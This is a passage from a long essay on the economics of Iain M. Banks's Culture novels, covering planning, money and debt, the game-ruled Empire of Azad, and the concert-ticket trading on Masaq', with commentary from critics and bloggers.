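In December 2002 a blogger reprinted the passage and remarked that Banks "commits a classic error very lucidly". According to the blogger, Banks wrongly thinks that planning happens only in planned economies, when in a market everyone plans at once. Some of those plans fail, but the blogger considered this better than making everyone agree on a single plan and stick to it. The blogger added that nobody can plan innovation collectively, because nobody knows what form it will take. The blogger also said that centrally planned economies themselves treated people as resources, and that Banks should read *The Gulag Archipelago*, Solzhenitsyn's history of the Soviet labour camps.

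The last point is a weak objection to the essay. Banks says that the planned economies of the past lacked what mattered most, the decisive participation of the citizenry, and labour camps clearly don't provide that. A critic may still suspect that central planning tends to produce camps whatever its founders intend, because dissenters have no other employer to turn to. Banks doesn't answer this objection in his paragraphs on economics.

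Banks has a better answer to the claim that everyone plans, which is that in a market some people's plans count for far more than others' because money backs them. The labourers in Bengal planned to eat but couldn't afford food. Hayek's tin price also combines everyone's knowledge only in proportion to what each person can pay, so a rich man's whim affects it more than a poor man's hunger. The market outcome is therefore not simply the sum of what everyone knows and wants, though this doesn't show that planners would do better.

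Innovation is the hardest of the three points for Banks. *The Culture and the benefit of mutation in free market economics* (2011), a post on another blog, gives the example of Facebook, which appeared unexpectedly and filled a need that hardly anyone had noticed. An economy focused on agreed goals would direct its resources to them, and the post raises the question of what would be left for an idea that serves none of them. Banks's remark about serendipity shows that he had seen the difficulty. A planned economy could set aside, say, a tenth of its resources for projects that no committee has approved. But someone would have to choose among the applicants, and the people choosing would be the same ones who had not seen the need.

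The Culture avoids the problem because nobody has to apply for very much. Damien Sullivan, writing as The Low Golden Willow in the mailing-list post *Re: LIT: Culture* (1997), argued that progress there would come from play, because people try new things to avoid boredom and curiosity is built into the Minds. A modest example is the man on Masaq' who wanted cable cars. He got factory time even though his scheme served nobody's plan and the Hub disliked it.

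### Citizens, Minds and spare capacity

The Culture is an odd example of the planning Banks defends, which depends on decisive participation by citizens. Later in the same essay, he writes that citizens may vote on any issue anyone raises, but that a Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out the decisions and monitors them. The humans involved generally serve by rota and are closer to liaison officers than to executives. Banks told Roberts that the Minds were "running the really complicated stuff". The critic Alan Jacobs goes further in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, and says that the Minds govern. So citizens can choose goals when they want to, but machines do most of the designing and carrying out that Banks said citizens must share in.

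Banks could reply that the condition applies only to planned economies and that the Culture no longer has one. That would remove the contradiction, but the Culture could then not serve as evidence that democratic planning works. He could also point out that Minds are citizens, but they are a tiny minority of thirty trillion people, and his condition requires input from the mass of the citizenry.

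Banks's best defence may be that people in the Culture take part in the economy all the time by asking for things. Their requests for coats, houses and so on together decide most of what the factories make. This participation is certainly continual and intimate, but it is also much like shopping without having to pay. Norman, writing about the cable cars, calls the Hub a "facilitator of the means of production", which fits this picture quite well, since people decide what they want and the Mind makes sure they get it.

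When someone can ask for a house by the sea without paying for it, the Hub learns that they want one but not what they would give up to have it, which Hayek would say is the knowledge that matters. A Mind might be clever enough to guess it. Sullivan thought Banks's figures implied that a single Mind could out-think the whole population of the Earth, and Norman notes that Minds can watch every part of the Culture's habitats at all times, so they could know a great deal about what people do. But Norman also quotes a passage from *The Player of Games* in which the narrator says that consciousness is private and treats the contents of a human brain as sacrosanct. A Mind that respects this has to infer what people want from what they say and do, as a shopkeeper does, although it can guess far better.

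The Culture avoids the calculation problem chiefly by having spare capacity, which the Minds' intelligence helps create, so it mostly doesn't have to guess how much each use of a resource is worth. If there is enough tin for everyone, nobody has to compare the value of one tonne with another, and it doesn't matter whether a cannery exaggerates its needs. The problem returns for things that factories can't make more of, such as seats at a popular concert.

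In his message, Sullivan accepted that money is a form of rationing, but pointed out that economists had proved it an efficient one under ideal conditions. He thought the Culture has no money because it has too little regular trade to need any, since people make things from unclaimed matter. He called this "a slowly-growing frontier economy" and denied that it was socialist. He supposed that if somebody asked for a mole of widgets (about 600 billion trillion), the local Mind would refuse, then provide a ship and some factory equipment so that the person could make them from unclaimed junk. The offer is generous, but the Mind decides how many widgets are too many, without a vote.

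## Culture citizens in societies that use money

In two of his early stories, Banks puts people who grew up without money into societies that use it. The characters in "The State of the Art" are on a Contact expedition to Earth in 1977 and can return to their ship whenever they like. The narrator of "A Gift from the Culture" has left the Culture for good and owes money to gangsters.

Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism 4* describes "The State of the Art" as a joke in which Banks deals with the inevitable question of what would happen if the Culture met Earth. Nearly all of it is narrated by Diziet Sma, a member of the expedition who later joins Special Circumstances. She is not impartial, because she wants the Culture to intervene. The ending reveals that a drone who works with her has edited the text, so readers get even her opponents' opinions through her and the drone.

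### Earth in 1977

The visitors find Earth exciting but not unusual. Yee (2000), reviewing *The State of the Art*, summarises their verdict as a textbook "stage three" culture obsessed with property and money. Sma encounters this obsession in Paris, where a notice in a courtyard forbids photographs without the owner's permission. "They want to own the light!" she complains (Goodreads, *The State of the Art Quotes*). A photograph takes nothing away from the courtyard, so she sees the rule as pure possessiveness. She doesn't seem to consider that the owner might want privacy.

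The expedition's main criticism of capitalism is that it sends food, shelter and fuel "away from those who need it most" and towards those who need it least, and that the locals are proud of this. One speaker adds that Earth already has more than enough food for everybody. This was roughly true, since the world's food supply in the mid-1970s was about 2,400 calories a day per person, slightly more than the average person needs. The speaker blames hunger on distribution, and says the poor don't revolt because of religion and their hopes of getting rich.

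The communist countries are criticized only slightly less. According to another passage, capitalism has contradictions built in, while socialism shows them only when people apply it stupidly. The passage jokes that the Soviet Union had to work hard to produce one "inspired lunatic" like Lysenko, the agronomist whose rejection of genetics damaged Soviet farming, while in the West even the dullest farmer can see that it makes more sense to burn his grain and melt his butter than to sell them. The joke is good, but the example is doubtful, because western Europe had too much butter and wine in the 1970s largely because governments guaranteed farmers a minimum price, which is hardly free enterprise. The passage also says that capitalism came first and set the rules, so its rivals will always be behind. That may excuse a shortage of foreign currency, but it doesn't excuse Lysenko, who owed his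 power to Stalin.

Sma wanted the generals of the juntas to find out that the future is, in Earth terms, "bright, bright red", a line that *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism* (Damnjanović 2023) uses as an epigraph. Her crewmate Li, the ship's self-declared captain, has become a *Star Trek* fan and is campaigning for the crew's votes. He serves them dishes grown from the cells of Idi Amin, General Pinochet and Richard Nixon, and promises to destroy Earth for being silly and boring, preferably by dropping a tiny black hole into its core.

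### The ship's decision

Supporters of contact admit that the Culture would spoil Earth, but they say its inhabitants are already doing that and may yet kill themselves in a nuclear war. The ship, the *Arbitrary*, prefers to watch. Its argument rests on the question of how the Culture can be sure that it is doing the right thing, which Sawyer (2008) quotes in the lecture notes *Utopias Module Week 12*. The Culture leaves Earth alone as a control, like the patients in a medical trial who don't get the drug. If Contact interfered with every civilisation at this stage, it would have nothing to compare the results with and couldn't tell whether it had helped. Earth is a suitable control because it is so ordinary.

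This fits what Banks told Roberts about wanting the Culture to prove statistically that its interference did good. The ship's opponents ask how many children must grow up afraid of the bomb so that the Culture can be certain, and "How long must we make them wait?" Doctors running a trial may withhold a drug only while they don't know whether it works. Contact interferes elsewhere because it believes that it usually does good, so it can't easily claim not to know whether interference would help Earth. The ship could reply that an average over many worlds is a poor guide to any one of them, and that Contact has to keep checking the average. But nobody has asked the people of Earth for the consent that patients in a trial give.

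The *Arbitrary* has no budget, so it can defend its refusal to help only by arguing that helping might do harm. A government on Earth that refuses to send food to a famine can also say that it has schools and hospitals to pay for.

### Linter's case against the Culture

Dervley Linter, a member of the expedition who has been living in Paris, decides to stay on Earth. He asks the ship to remove the abilities the Culture gave his body, so that he will be like the people around him. Sma is appalled, but the ship does as he asks. Sawyer asks whether a citizen of utopia can voluntarily reject it, and the ship clearly thinks so. It tells Sma that if the Culture believes in anything, it is "surely in freedom, more than anything else".

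Linter complains that the Culture seems to give people things but really takes away their choices, and with them their "potential for being really good or even slightly bad". A poor man in Paris who shares his dinner may go hungry the next day. Someone who can have any amount of food loses nothing by giving some away, so it is hard to call her generous. It is also easy to be honest when you have nothing to gain by lying, and brave when a machine will rescue you. If being good means doing right when you stand to lose by it, a society where nobody does will be full of pleasant people whose goodness is untested.

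He also thinks that life in the Culture is unreal. The people of Earth, he tells Sma, are "real because they live the way they have to", and the Culture's people aren't, because they live the way they want to. A farmer has to deal with weather and soil that he didn't choose. Culture citizens face few such constraints, since they can undo nearly any decision, even about which sex to be. They can look for hardship, but it is a kind of game because they can stop it at any moment. The same is true of Sma, who has a terminal with her and a ship overhead however cold and dirty the city she is exploring.

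*Consider Phlebas* provides some support for Linter. According to an appendix passage that Damnjanović quotes, the Culture can satisfy every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless", and it justifies its comfortable life by the good that Contact does elsewhere. People who want their lives to matter therefore have to seek out the kind of suffering they have abolished at home. Linter could say that the whole expedition is on Earth for this reason, and that he differs only in planning to stay.

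Sma answers that people on Earth will call anything natural, including greed and racial hatred, if it suits them. This rebuts the view that Earth is better because it is closer to nature, but Linter's point was about necessity. A better answer is that Linter lives on Earth by choice, so by his own test he is no more real than Sma. He might reply that this will change once the ship has altered him and left, because he will then have to accept whatever happens to him, with no way back.

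The more serious problem is that the goodness Linter admires depends on other people's suffering. The poor man's gift matters because someone is hungry, and it would be odd to want hunger to continue so that people can be generous. Linter may be right that the Culture has lost something by making virtue easy, but a starving child would presumably accept that loss in order to eat.

Linter's new life ends soon after it begins, when attackers murder him in New York. Norman notes that Sma tries to save him by calling for help on her terminal. His death doesn't prove him wrong, since he wanted a life in which things could go permanently wrong. A reader in *THE STATE OF THE ART discussion (The Culture group read)*, on LibraryThing, complained that the story is Linter's, yet "we never get inside his head". The complaint is fair, and it means that his argument has to persuade readers even though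 the story is told by a friend who thinks he is making a terrible mistake.

### Wrobik's debt

Wrobik, the narrator of "A Gift from the Culture", says he left the Culture because it bored him and because Contact sometimes did the things it was supposed to prevent, such as starting wars and assassinating people. He now lives in a poor part of a foreign city with a local lover, Maust. Wrobik used to be a woman and, according to TV Tropes, refuses to change back because he has given up nearly every advantage of his Culture biology.

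According to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*, he is in debt to two gangsters, Kaddus and Cruizell, who offer to forgive the debt if he shoots down an incoming spacecraft, and he agrees.

A Culture citizen living outside the Culture has to pay for food and a room, and these ordinary needs give lenders their first hold over him. When he falls into debt, they gain a claim on whatever he earns or does next. Nobody could gain such a claim by lending to him on an Orbital, because he could have anything they offered just by asking for it.

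Since Wrobik can't pay, the gangsters can choose what to accept instead. A neighbour who had lent him a coat could ask for a coat back, but a debt of money can be exchanged for almost anything, and these creditors want a ship destroyed. They have picked Wrobik because the weapon is a Culture gun, which, as Black Gate points out, works only for people who are biologically of the Culture. He has refused to use the advantages of his Culture body, but it is now the only valuable thing he has to sell.

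Running away would cost money too, and would leave Maust within the gangsters' reach. In the Culture, Wrobik could have called for help on his terminal and moved to another Orbital, where a house and a meal would have been waiting. He left the Culture partly because of its assassinations, but ends up using a Culture weapon to kill people for criminals.

Wrobik's debt puts him in the gangsters' power and lets them present a massacre as repayment, but it only partly explains their hold over him. A bank couldn't have made the same demand, because courts don't enforce agreements to commit murder, and in many countries a debtor who can't pay can go bankrupt and start again. The gangsters could have threatened to hurt Maust even if Wrobik had owed them nothing.

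People can also be coerced within the Culture, though not through their need for food. In *The Player of Games*, a drone blackmails Gurgeh on his home Orbital with evidence that he tried to cheat in a game. Gurgeh gives in because he cares about his reputation, which the Culture can't manufacture for him.

Wrobik has a real moral choice, as Linter might point out, since he could refuse and take the consequences. Refusing would be more heroic than anything Gurgeh is likely to do at home, but it is a lot to ask of a frightened man with no money.

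### "Money implies poverty"

When money tempts Wrobik to do something he shouldn't, he remembers an old Culture saying, "Money is a sign of poverty". In "The State of the Art" it appears as "Money implies poverty", with a suggestion to engrave it over the hangar door of every ship like the *Arbitrary*. Banks explained it in The Courier's *Author Iain M Banks on latest Culture novel Surface Detail*: "If you have enough of everything, you don't need money."

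This is the same argument as his comparison of a chequebook to a ration book: wherever people need money, there isn't enough of something.

The Culture can do without money for things that a factory can make. If a member of the *Arbitrary*'s crew demanded wages and the ship handed over a fist-sized diamond, it would buy nothing, because everyone else aboard could have one too. Its owner would probably soon lose interest in it.

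A society can abolish money and still be poor, though. In 1977, the year of the *Arbitrary*'s visit, people were starving in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge had abolished money two years earlier. When there isn't enough rice, there has to be some way to decide who gets it, and leaving the decision to armed officials is usually worse than using prices.

"Poverty" is also too strong a word. A rich town may have plenty of food and housing but only a few houses with a view of the lake, and it can use money to decide who lives in them without anyone being poor. The Culture has shortages like this too. On Masaq', people improvise a currency to get concert tickets.

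If the expedition is right that Earth has enough food for everyone, money isn't needed to ration it, yet who eats still depends on money. This is a more serious criticism than the saying that money is a sign of poverty, because it makes money a cause of poverty too. It also suggests that Banks's comparison of chequebooks to ration books understates how unequal money is. In Britain during the Second World War, ration books gave most adults the same allowance of butter, whereas a chequebook lets a rich man buy as much as he can afford.

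Besides rationing, money is used to measure costs, and prices carry information about them. The Culture could do some of this without money by counting the energy or materials a project takes, as long as nobody could own or spend the units.

Money also records what people owe one another, and people can owe things even when goods are plentiful. Ten musicians on an Orbital, for example, might agree to play at each other's concerts and write down who owes whom an evening. Over time they could start passing the debts on, so that a flautist who is owed an evening by a cellist uses that debt to pay a drummer. The debts would then be a small currency, though none of the musicians is poor and only their time is scarce.

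*Dear Iain Banks 2* (2024), a blog post, coins the word "aplutism" for the Culture's denial of money, and its definition includes the claim that money is "always a fiction". In a sense it is, but so is a promise, and both have effects because people act on them. The comparison with a ration book leaves out debt. Someone who uses up a ration book can't have any more butter, but doesn't owe anybody a favour, whereas Wrobik had the gun because he owed one. The musicians' currency would be much less dangerous, since a flautist who owed evenings of playing could refuse and still have dinner.

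## The Empire of Azad in The Player of Games

The Empire of Azad in *The Player of Games* is rich, cruel and strictly ranked, and nearly everyone in it is under the kind of claim that the gangsters had on Wrobik. Gurgeh goes there to play the game that decides who rules. Most of what he and the reader learn about the empire comes from Culture drones, who have reasons to want him to dislike it.

### Who owns whom

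Flere-Imsaho, the drone that accompanies Gurgeh, tells him that everything he sees or touches in Azad will belong to a person or an institution, and that everyone he meets will be aware of their rank. Norman points out that the speech makes ordinary property sound strange, because neither the drone nor Gurgeh grew up with it.

The drone then extends the idea from things to people. The Azadians are proud of abolishing slavery, but the drone says anyone who has to sell their labour or talents is still partly owned by whoever can afford to buy them. Soldiers, who are male, give themselves up most completely, since they face death if they disobey. Females enter marriage contracts, which the drone describes as selling their bodies.

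These arrangements are less alike than the drone suggests. A soldier who would be executed for deserting is close to being a slave, but a clerk can quit. How free she is to do so depends on what she can live on afterwards, and many people in Azad have very little to fall back on. The drone shows Gurgeh a shantytown on the outskirts of a city, where the city gets unskilled labour. Many of its people came from the countryside, where "an ingeniously unfair property-tax system" and a reorganisation of farming had driven them off the land. Someone with a plot to go back to could have refused a bad wage, but the tax removes that choice without any employer having to threaten anybody.

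Worthil, the drone that first briefs Gurgeh, says that empires do not exist to use resources efficiently or to spread happiness, and that they do either only in spite of corruption and favouritism. Gurgeh learns from his own reading that Azad is both "fabulously rich and grindingly poor". The people who profit from this waste also make the rules, so better prices or faster computers would not cure it.

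Azadians have three sexes. Males provide sperm. Apices, the intermediate sex, provide the egg and pass it, once fertilised, to a female, who carries the child. Apices hold nearly all the power, males mostly serve as soldiers and labourers, and females are treated more or less as possessions. According to Worthil, the apices have also used eugenics to lower the intelligence of the other two sexes, so that a ranking they imposed by force now looks natural. The narrator explains that English has no pronoun for an apex and so uses the pronoun of the dominant sex in the reader's society, which is "he" in the published book.

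The empire's history includes sterilisation, mass deportation and something close to genocide, and its courts impose torture and brutal deaths as ordinary sentences. Banks makes Azad so cruel that the Culture easily looks better, as would almost any society, including most on Earth. Comparing the Culture with a decent, prosperous country that still used money would have been a harder test of whether people need to do without it.

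### A game that hands out the government

A review in the Morning Star describes the game of Azad as having a vast three-dimensional board with "a dizzying array of cards, pieces, and strategies". The main boards are big enough for players to walk on, and some of the pieces are partly alive. According to *The State at Play* (Horová, 2022), the empire holds the tournament every six years, and the overall winner becomes emperor. The game is also the examination for posts in the civil service, the courts, the army and the church, so a player who loses in a middle round may still get a good career.

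Worthil says that the tournament also decides policy, and that its result has less to do with who will rule than with which tendency in the ruling class will prevail and which economic theory the government will follow. The official justification is that Azad is complex enough to be a model of life itself: "Whoever succeeds at the game succeeds in life". This is partly true by definition, since the winners get the best jobs, so their success does not show that good players govern well.

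Horová explains how the game preserves the social order. Anyone may enter in theory, but only privileged people can get the education and training needed to reach the higher levels. They win and take the important posts, where they can keep good training scarce. The losers seem to have lost fairly, and the hierarchy survives each tournament. Imperial China's competitive examinations, which Heath credits in *Why the Culture Wins* with promoting effective administration, had a similar effect. Most men could sit them, but few families could afford the years of study, and the set texts taught respect for rank.

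A player's style in Azad expresses a political outlook because the game leaves so much for the player to organise. Chess players can be aggressive or patient, but this doesn't reveal their politics, because the rules give them all the same pieces. An Azad player has to decide how to organise territory, resources and forces. One player might put strong pieces in command of weak ones and sacrifice the weak freely. Another might spread strength evenly, so that pieces protect their neighbours. Over several days, such decisions add up to something like a constitution. Gurgeh is well prepared to notice this because, as a scholar, he has long been fascinated by how much a society's games reveal about "its ethos, its philosophy, its very soul".

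Norman treats Azad as a capitalist dystopia and compares the game with the deregulated markets of the Thatcher years, where people gambled and suffered real losses. The property, wage labour and shantytown support his reading, but the game doesn't. The winner's theory applies to everyone until the next tournament, whereas a bad theory in a market mainly ruins the firms that act on it. This arrangement is closer to a planned economy whose planners qualify by playing a game, but it lacks the participation by ordinary citizens that Banks thought planning needed.

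### From boredom to blackmail

At home on Chiark, Gurgeh is famous and bored. He complains that a gambling game loses much of its enjoyment in a society without money or possessions. His old friend Chamlis, a drone, reminds him that gamblers used to enjoy the chance of losing their houses, their estates and perhaps their children. "You want something you can't have, Gurgeh," it tells him. It adds that he should have chosen the middle name Shequi, which means gambler, instead of Morat, which means game-player.

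In an essay also titled *The Player of Games*, Walter (2015) thinks that Gurgeh's real problem is how to be special in a society of equals. He solves it by being the best at games, because the Culture can give everyone a house but not first place. This also makes him rather old-fashioned. He has never changed sex, which people around him find odd, and his friend Yay turns him down because she feels he wants to take her "like a piece, like an area".

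Special Circumstances asks Gurgeh about making a long journey, and he hesitates. Then, in a public match against a talented young opponent, he sees a chance at a perfect win, which nobody in the Culture has ever achieved. Mawhrin-Skel, a drone that says Special Circumstances rejected it, offers to help him cheat. Gurgeh accepts but still fails to get the perfect win, and the drone keeps a recording. It threatens to publish the recording unless he takes the job and uses his position to get the drone reinstated. He spends about two years travelling to Azad while the ship's Mind teaches him the game.

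### The city at night

The Azadians expect Gurgeh to lose early, but he keeps winning and becomes absorbed in the game. Azad offers him the danger that Chamlis said he couldn't have. Vector's *Forceful and Fuzzy Games in the Novels of Iain [M.] Banks* (2021) argues that games in Banks's fiction affect the people who play them, and Azad seems to affect Gurgeh. Alan Jacobs notes in The New Atlantis that Gurgeh's personality also changes noticeably when he stops speaking Marain, the language the Minds designed for the Culture, and speaks the Azadians' language nearly all the time.

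In his most dangerous gamble, Gurgeh accepts a bet proposed by one of his opponents, a judge, that the loser of their game will be castrated. The stakes are less equal than they look, because Culture medicine could restore whatever Gurgeh lost.

Gurgeh is losing this match when Flere-Imsaho takes him for a walk through the capital at night. HiLobrow's *Vurt Your Enthusiasm (4)* (2024) describes what he sees: the strong savaging the weak, and maimed people begging or selling themselves. The drone then shows him what Azadians watch on their screens. The widely available channels carry ordinary pornography, and a more exclusive tier shows violence and humiliation. The state produces the programmes on the most exclusive channels, which show torture and killing, and encrypts them so that only people at the very top can watch. The secrecy suggests that the rulers expect their subjects to object.

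According to HiLobrow, the walk shows Gurgeh what is at stake and renews his resolve. He goes back and wins, and the judge undergoes the castration, so Gurgeh's disgust at the empire's cruelty helps cause another mutilation. What he sees in the city is real, but the timing is suspicious, because the drone, acting for Special Circumstances, could have shown it to him at any point in his stay and chose a night when he was losing.

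### Hamin's questions

Hamin, an elderly apex who heads one of the empire's great colleges, questions Gurgeh about the Culture. They talk about owning planets and commanding ships, which are natural ambitions for a powerful person in Azad. These ambitions make little sense in the Culture, where few people live on planets and nobody needs to own land. A human who claimed command of a Culture ship would still be a passenger, as Li was aboard the *Arbitrary* despite the title.

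Hamin assumes that people want power over places and other people, and that a society which doesn't offer it must be holding them back, while Gurgeh assumes that nobody would want such power if they could already live as they liked. Both are generalising from their own societies, and Gurgeh ought to know better, since he has just travelled to the Empire because an easy life was not enough for him. Hamin could also have asked who does command the ships. The Minds do, and Gurgeh takes this for granted much as Hamin takes emperors for granted.

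Hamin also asks whether the Culture forbids anything. Gurgeh tells him that it has no written laws and almost no crime, because people have little motive for it and their terminals make it hard to get away with. A slap-drone would follow a murderer around, and few people would invite the murderer to parties. This must hardly sound like punishment to someone from Azad, where judges order torture.

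### The last match

Late in the tournament, after going back to speaking some Marain, Gurgeh realises that he has been playing "as the Culture". He spreads his forces across the board in a loose network without a clear chain of command, and they fight only when an opponent attacks them. He had thought of the quiet early part of each game as preparation for battle, but now he sees that he would have played it in much the same way if he had been alone on the board.

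The final takes place on Echronedal, a planet where a belt of fire regularly sweeps round the only continent. Emperor Nicosar plays as the empire, and for a while Gurgeh thinks he is beaten. He recovers, and by the end the board looks like a war between the two civilisations. When Nicosar sees that he is losing, he has his guards slaughter the spectators and lets the fire into the castle. A shot meant for Gurgeh bounces off Flere-Imsaho and kills the emperor. The drone won't say clearly whether this was luck. The empire collapses soon afterwards.

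Flere-Imsaho then tells Gurgeh what the trip was for. Special Circumstances wanted to discredit the game because it held the empire together, and the empire had been ready to fall for decades. On the night before the final, without Gurgeh's knowledge, the drone had told Nicosar that the Culture would destroy the empire if Gurgeh won and stay away if he lost. When Gurgeh asks whether the Culture would really have invaded, the drone says it has no idea, and that Nicosar believed the threat.

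Gurgeh never learns that the drone Flere-Imsaho, who turns out to be the narrator, was also Mawhrin-Skel. The same drone set up his disgrace, chose what he saw of Azad and turned his match into an ultimatum to the empire.

### What Azad makes visible

Azad makes it easier to notice what the Culture lacks. Banks's descriptions of life on Chiark mention no rent, wages or landlords, but readers may not notice their absence until Flere-Imsaho has to explain ownership to Gurgeh. Azad also draws attention to the absence of public office in the Culture. The best player in Azad becomes emperor, but Gurgeh's skill at games brings him only admirers and invitations to lecture, with no authority over anyone on Chiark.

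There are a few exceptions. Norman notes that Chiark's university has professors and that Special Circumstances appears to be hard to get into. Mawhrin-Skel's story of being rejected was probably a lie, but Gurgeh believed it, so he must have thought the Culture had at least one kind of post that someone might commit blackmail to get.

Gurgeh's attraction to Azad weakens the contrast more seriously. He is the Culture's best player, yet he finds the empire thrilling as well as disgusting, at least until the drone takes him into the streets. This suggests that the Culture does not satisfy everyone. Special Circumstances also treats him rather as an Azad player treats a useful piece. Damnjanović quotes the critic Paul Kincaid, who finds utopia in the experience of individuals living in the Culture and anti-utopia in its dealings with other societies. Gurgeh's case is worse, because he is a Culture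 citizen and the manipulation starts on his home Orbital.

### Did the better values win?

Some readers have taken the final as evidence about the real world. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that Gurgeh's victory shows the Culture's values to be "a winning strategy", even in a game designed by a ruthlessly competitive society. He thinks these values win because they are the sum of many small decisions with clear moral force. Most people agree, for instance, that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and it is then easy to argue that this applies to everyone's children. He claims only that there is a statistical tendency towards fairness, democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could speed it up.

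Continuations' *Machina Deus*, a sympathetic blog post about Amodei's essay, notes that the society he admires is ruled by "benevolent machine gods". Boucher and McAvan object more strongly, arguing that readers like Amodei miss Banks's irony and that the whole contest is a trick by superintelligent machines. They are a little unfair to Amodei in reporting him as saying that the Culture wins by using AI to cut competition short, but they are right about the plot, and Amodei's summary leaves out the blackmail and the lies.

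Even without the trick, Gurgeh's victory would be weak evidence. The Minds picked him because they thought he could win. A Mind taught him, and he could use his drug glands to sharpen his thinking. He is also one of the least typical people in the Culture, a possessive man who loves winning, and this may have helped him in Azad as much as his principles did. Even if the Culture's values produced its wealth and machines, its power is not evidence for those values, because Banks gave it that power. He also never gives the full rules of Azad, so readers cannot check whether a loose network of pieces beats a chain of command.

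Heath, who doesn't discuss Azad, explains the Culture's success differently. He argues that the Culture wins because its way of life spreads best, and that Contact helps by arranging for the side that shares the Culture's values to win. If he is right, the Culture's victories show that it is attractive and powerful, but not that it is good.

Better evidence for Amodei's view comes from outside the novel. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play a simple game against one another many times. In each round, each program either cooperates or cheats. They get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets five and the other gets nothing. Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, earned the highest total.

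Over ten rounds, two Tit for Tat programs score 30 points each, while two programs that always cheat score only 10 each. But Tit for Tat loses to a program that always cheats by 9 points to 14. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, and it came first in Axelrod's tournaments only because he added up the points from all the matches. In a final with one winner, like Gurgeh's against Nicosar, a player who always cheated would have beaten a Tit for Tat player and become emperor.

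Gurgeh's victory therefore can't show that cooperating with a rival is beneficial. At most, it suggests that a side whose members help one another can beat one that relies on orders. This may well be true of people, but it is hard to test with pieces on a board, which have no interests of their own and don't need persuading to help. Gurgeh moves all his pieces himself, so one player controls even his leaderless network.

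## The concert tickets in Look to Windward and what stays scarce

The people of the Orbital Masaq' come close to reinventing money to get into a concert. Ziller, a famous composer in exile from the Chelgrians, has written a symphony about two suns destroyed eight hundred years earlier in the Culture's war with the Idirans. It will premiere in an open-air bowl on the night the light of the second explosion reaches Masaq'. The Orbital has about fifty billion inhabitants, according to Kirkus Reviews' *LOOK TO WINDWARD*. If the bowl held a hundred thousand people, it would have room for one inhabitant in 500,000.

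### What people offer for a seat

The Hub talks to people through an avatar, a silver-skinned body. The avatar tells Kabe, an ambassador from another species, about the scramble for tickets. Some people are inviting people they can't stand to dinner, booking cruises with them and even agreeing to go camping with them. Some have traded sex for tickets or agreed to pregnancies. Others have altered their looks, or started to change sex, to please a lover. Jo Lindsay Walton, who blogs about economics in science fiction as JLW, quotes the end of the speech, where the avatar says that these bargains have gone beyond barter to "a form of liquidity regarding future considerations that sounds remarkably like money".

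Some of these trades require a large sacrifice. Banks explains in his essay that each person in the Culture, by convention, gives birth to one child, so someone who agrees to a pregnancy for a ticket may be using up the only one they expected to have. A change of sex takes about a year, so some of the lovers must have accepted a promise.

Buyers can't trade ordinary goods for a ticket, because a ticket holder can already have any coat or house for the asking. A commenter on Farrell's *The economics of abundance* (2003), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, noticed that holders would accept very few things in exchange, and could think only of romantic favours. Buyers on Masaq' have to offer something that a machine can't supply, usually their company or their body. This makes the exchange more personal than a sale for money, in which a stranger can buy a ticket and never see the seller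 again. But nobody needs the concert to live, so ticket holders don't have the kind of threat that Wrobik's creditors could use.

The avatar describes the trading without explaining how people first got tickets. If the Hub drew lots, some seats would go to the mildly curious while people who had loved Ziller's music for a century got none. A queue would favour whoever heard the news first. The Hub could ask people how badly they wanted to go, but they would exaggerate, as the cannery did about tin. Any of these methods would lead to trading, because some ticket holders would rather have something else that people without tickets would gladly provide.

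Trading pleases both sides but spoils the fairness of a lottery, since charming people have more to offer than dull ones. The Hub could have stopped it by making each ticket valid for one named person, but it seems delighted. It tells Kabe that the whole business is barbaric in a romantic way, and treats it as one of the brief fashions that occasionally sweep the Orbital. It is puzzled only by everyone's sudden love of live symphonies, because it has warned them that there will be no room to dance.

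A recording won't do partly because of fashion, which also helps explain why people prefer real travel to virtual reality. The date matters too, because people can play a recording on any evening, but the light from that explosion will pass Masaq' only once. Readers of Farrell's post added that people on Earth pay for second-hand CDs when they could download the same songs for nothing, and for natural diamonds when synthetic ones are physically identical.

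### From a dinner to a currency

Suppose a botanist on Masaq' has a ticket and wants company on a three-week walk. A cook wants the ticket but hates walking, and she can offer only a good dinner, which the botanist doesn't want. A diver doesn't care about walks or concerts, but he would join the walk in return for one of the cook's dinners. No two of them can make a deal.

The cook solves this by writing a note that promises dinner for ten to whoever brings it to her. The botanist has no use for a dinner, but she trades her ticket for the note because she knows that the diver does. She then gives him the note in return for his company on the walk. He can take it to the cook and claim the dinner, after which she tears it up and the exchange is complete.

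He can also pass the note on. If he gives it to a violinist for a lesson, and she takes it only because she expects somebody else to accept it from her, it has become a small currency. Soon people may say that a ticket costs four dinners, even when nobody involved wants a dinner. This can happen because the note doesn't name the person who may use it, people trust the cook to keep her word, and they expect others to trust her too. A promise of sex or a pregnancy could hardly circulate like this, since it matters who collects. The promises used as currency must have been mostly dinners and perhaps cruises.

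JLW reads the episode as a sexually liberal version of the commodity theory of money, in which people begin with awkward swaps and move on to something easier to trade. On this reading, Banks has failed "to fully erase money" from the Culture. The order of events fits the theory, but promises circulate on Masaq' rather than a commodity such as gold or cigarettes. That is closer to the rival view, which the anthropologist David Graeber defended in *Debt* (2011), that money grew out of what people owed one another. Graeber also argued that barter is mostly found among people who already know about money but happen to have none. The people of Masaq' have all heard of money too, so their example can't show that a society that had never heard of it would invent it.

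The blog post *Dear Iain Banks 2* takes the episode as a sign that money can't be permanently eliminated. It calls money a relatively civilised way to ration scarce things and lists the alternatives as brute force, connections and tradition. This leaves out lotteries and queues, which are also reasonably civilised. For a concert, money has an advantage over both because it lets people show how much they want to go by what they give up. This is fair only if everyone has about the same amount of money.

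An appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, which Banks presents as part of a history of the Idiran war for readers on Earth, is more critical of money. In a passage that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reprints in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), the Culture regards money as "a crude, over-complicated and inefficient form of rationing" and has no use for it because its factories can exceed every reasonable demand. For tickets, though, money would be simpler and quicker than camping with someone you dislike. Wanting to hear a symphony in the hall is also a reasonable demand, and no factory can meet it for everyone.

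### Six hundred Orbitals

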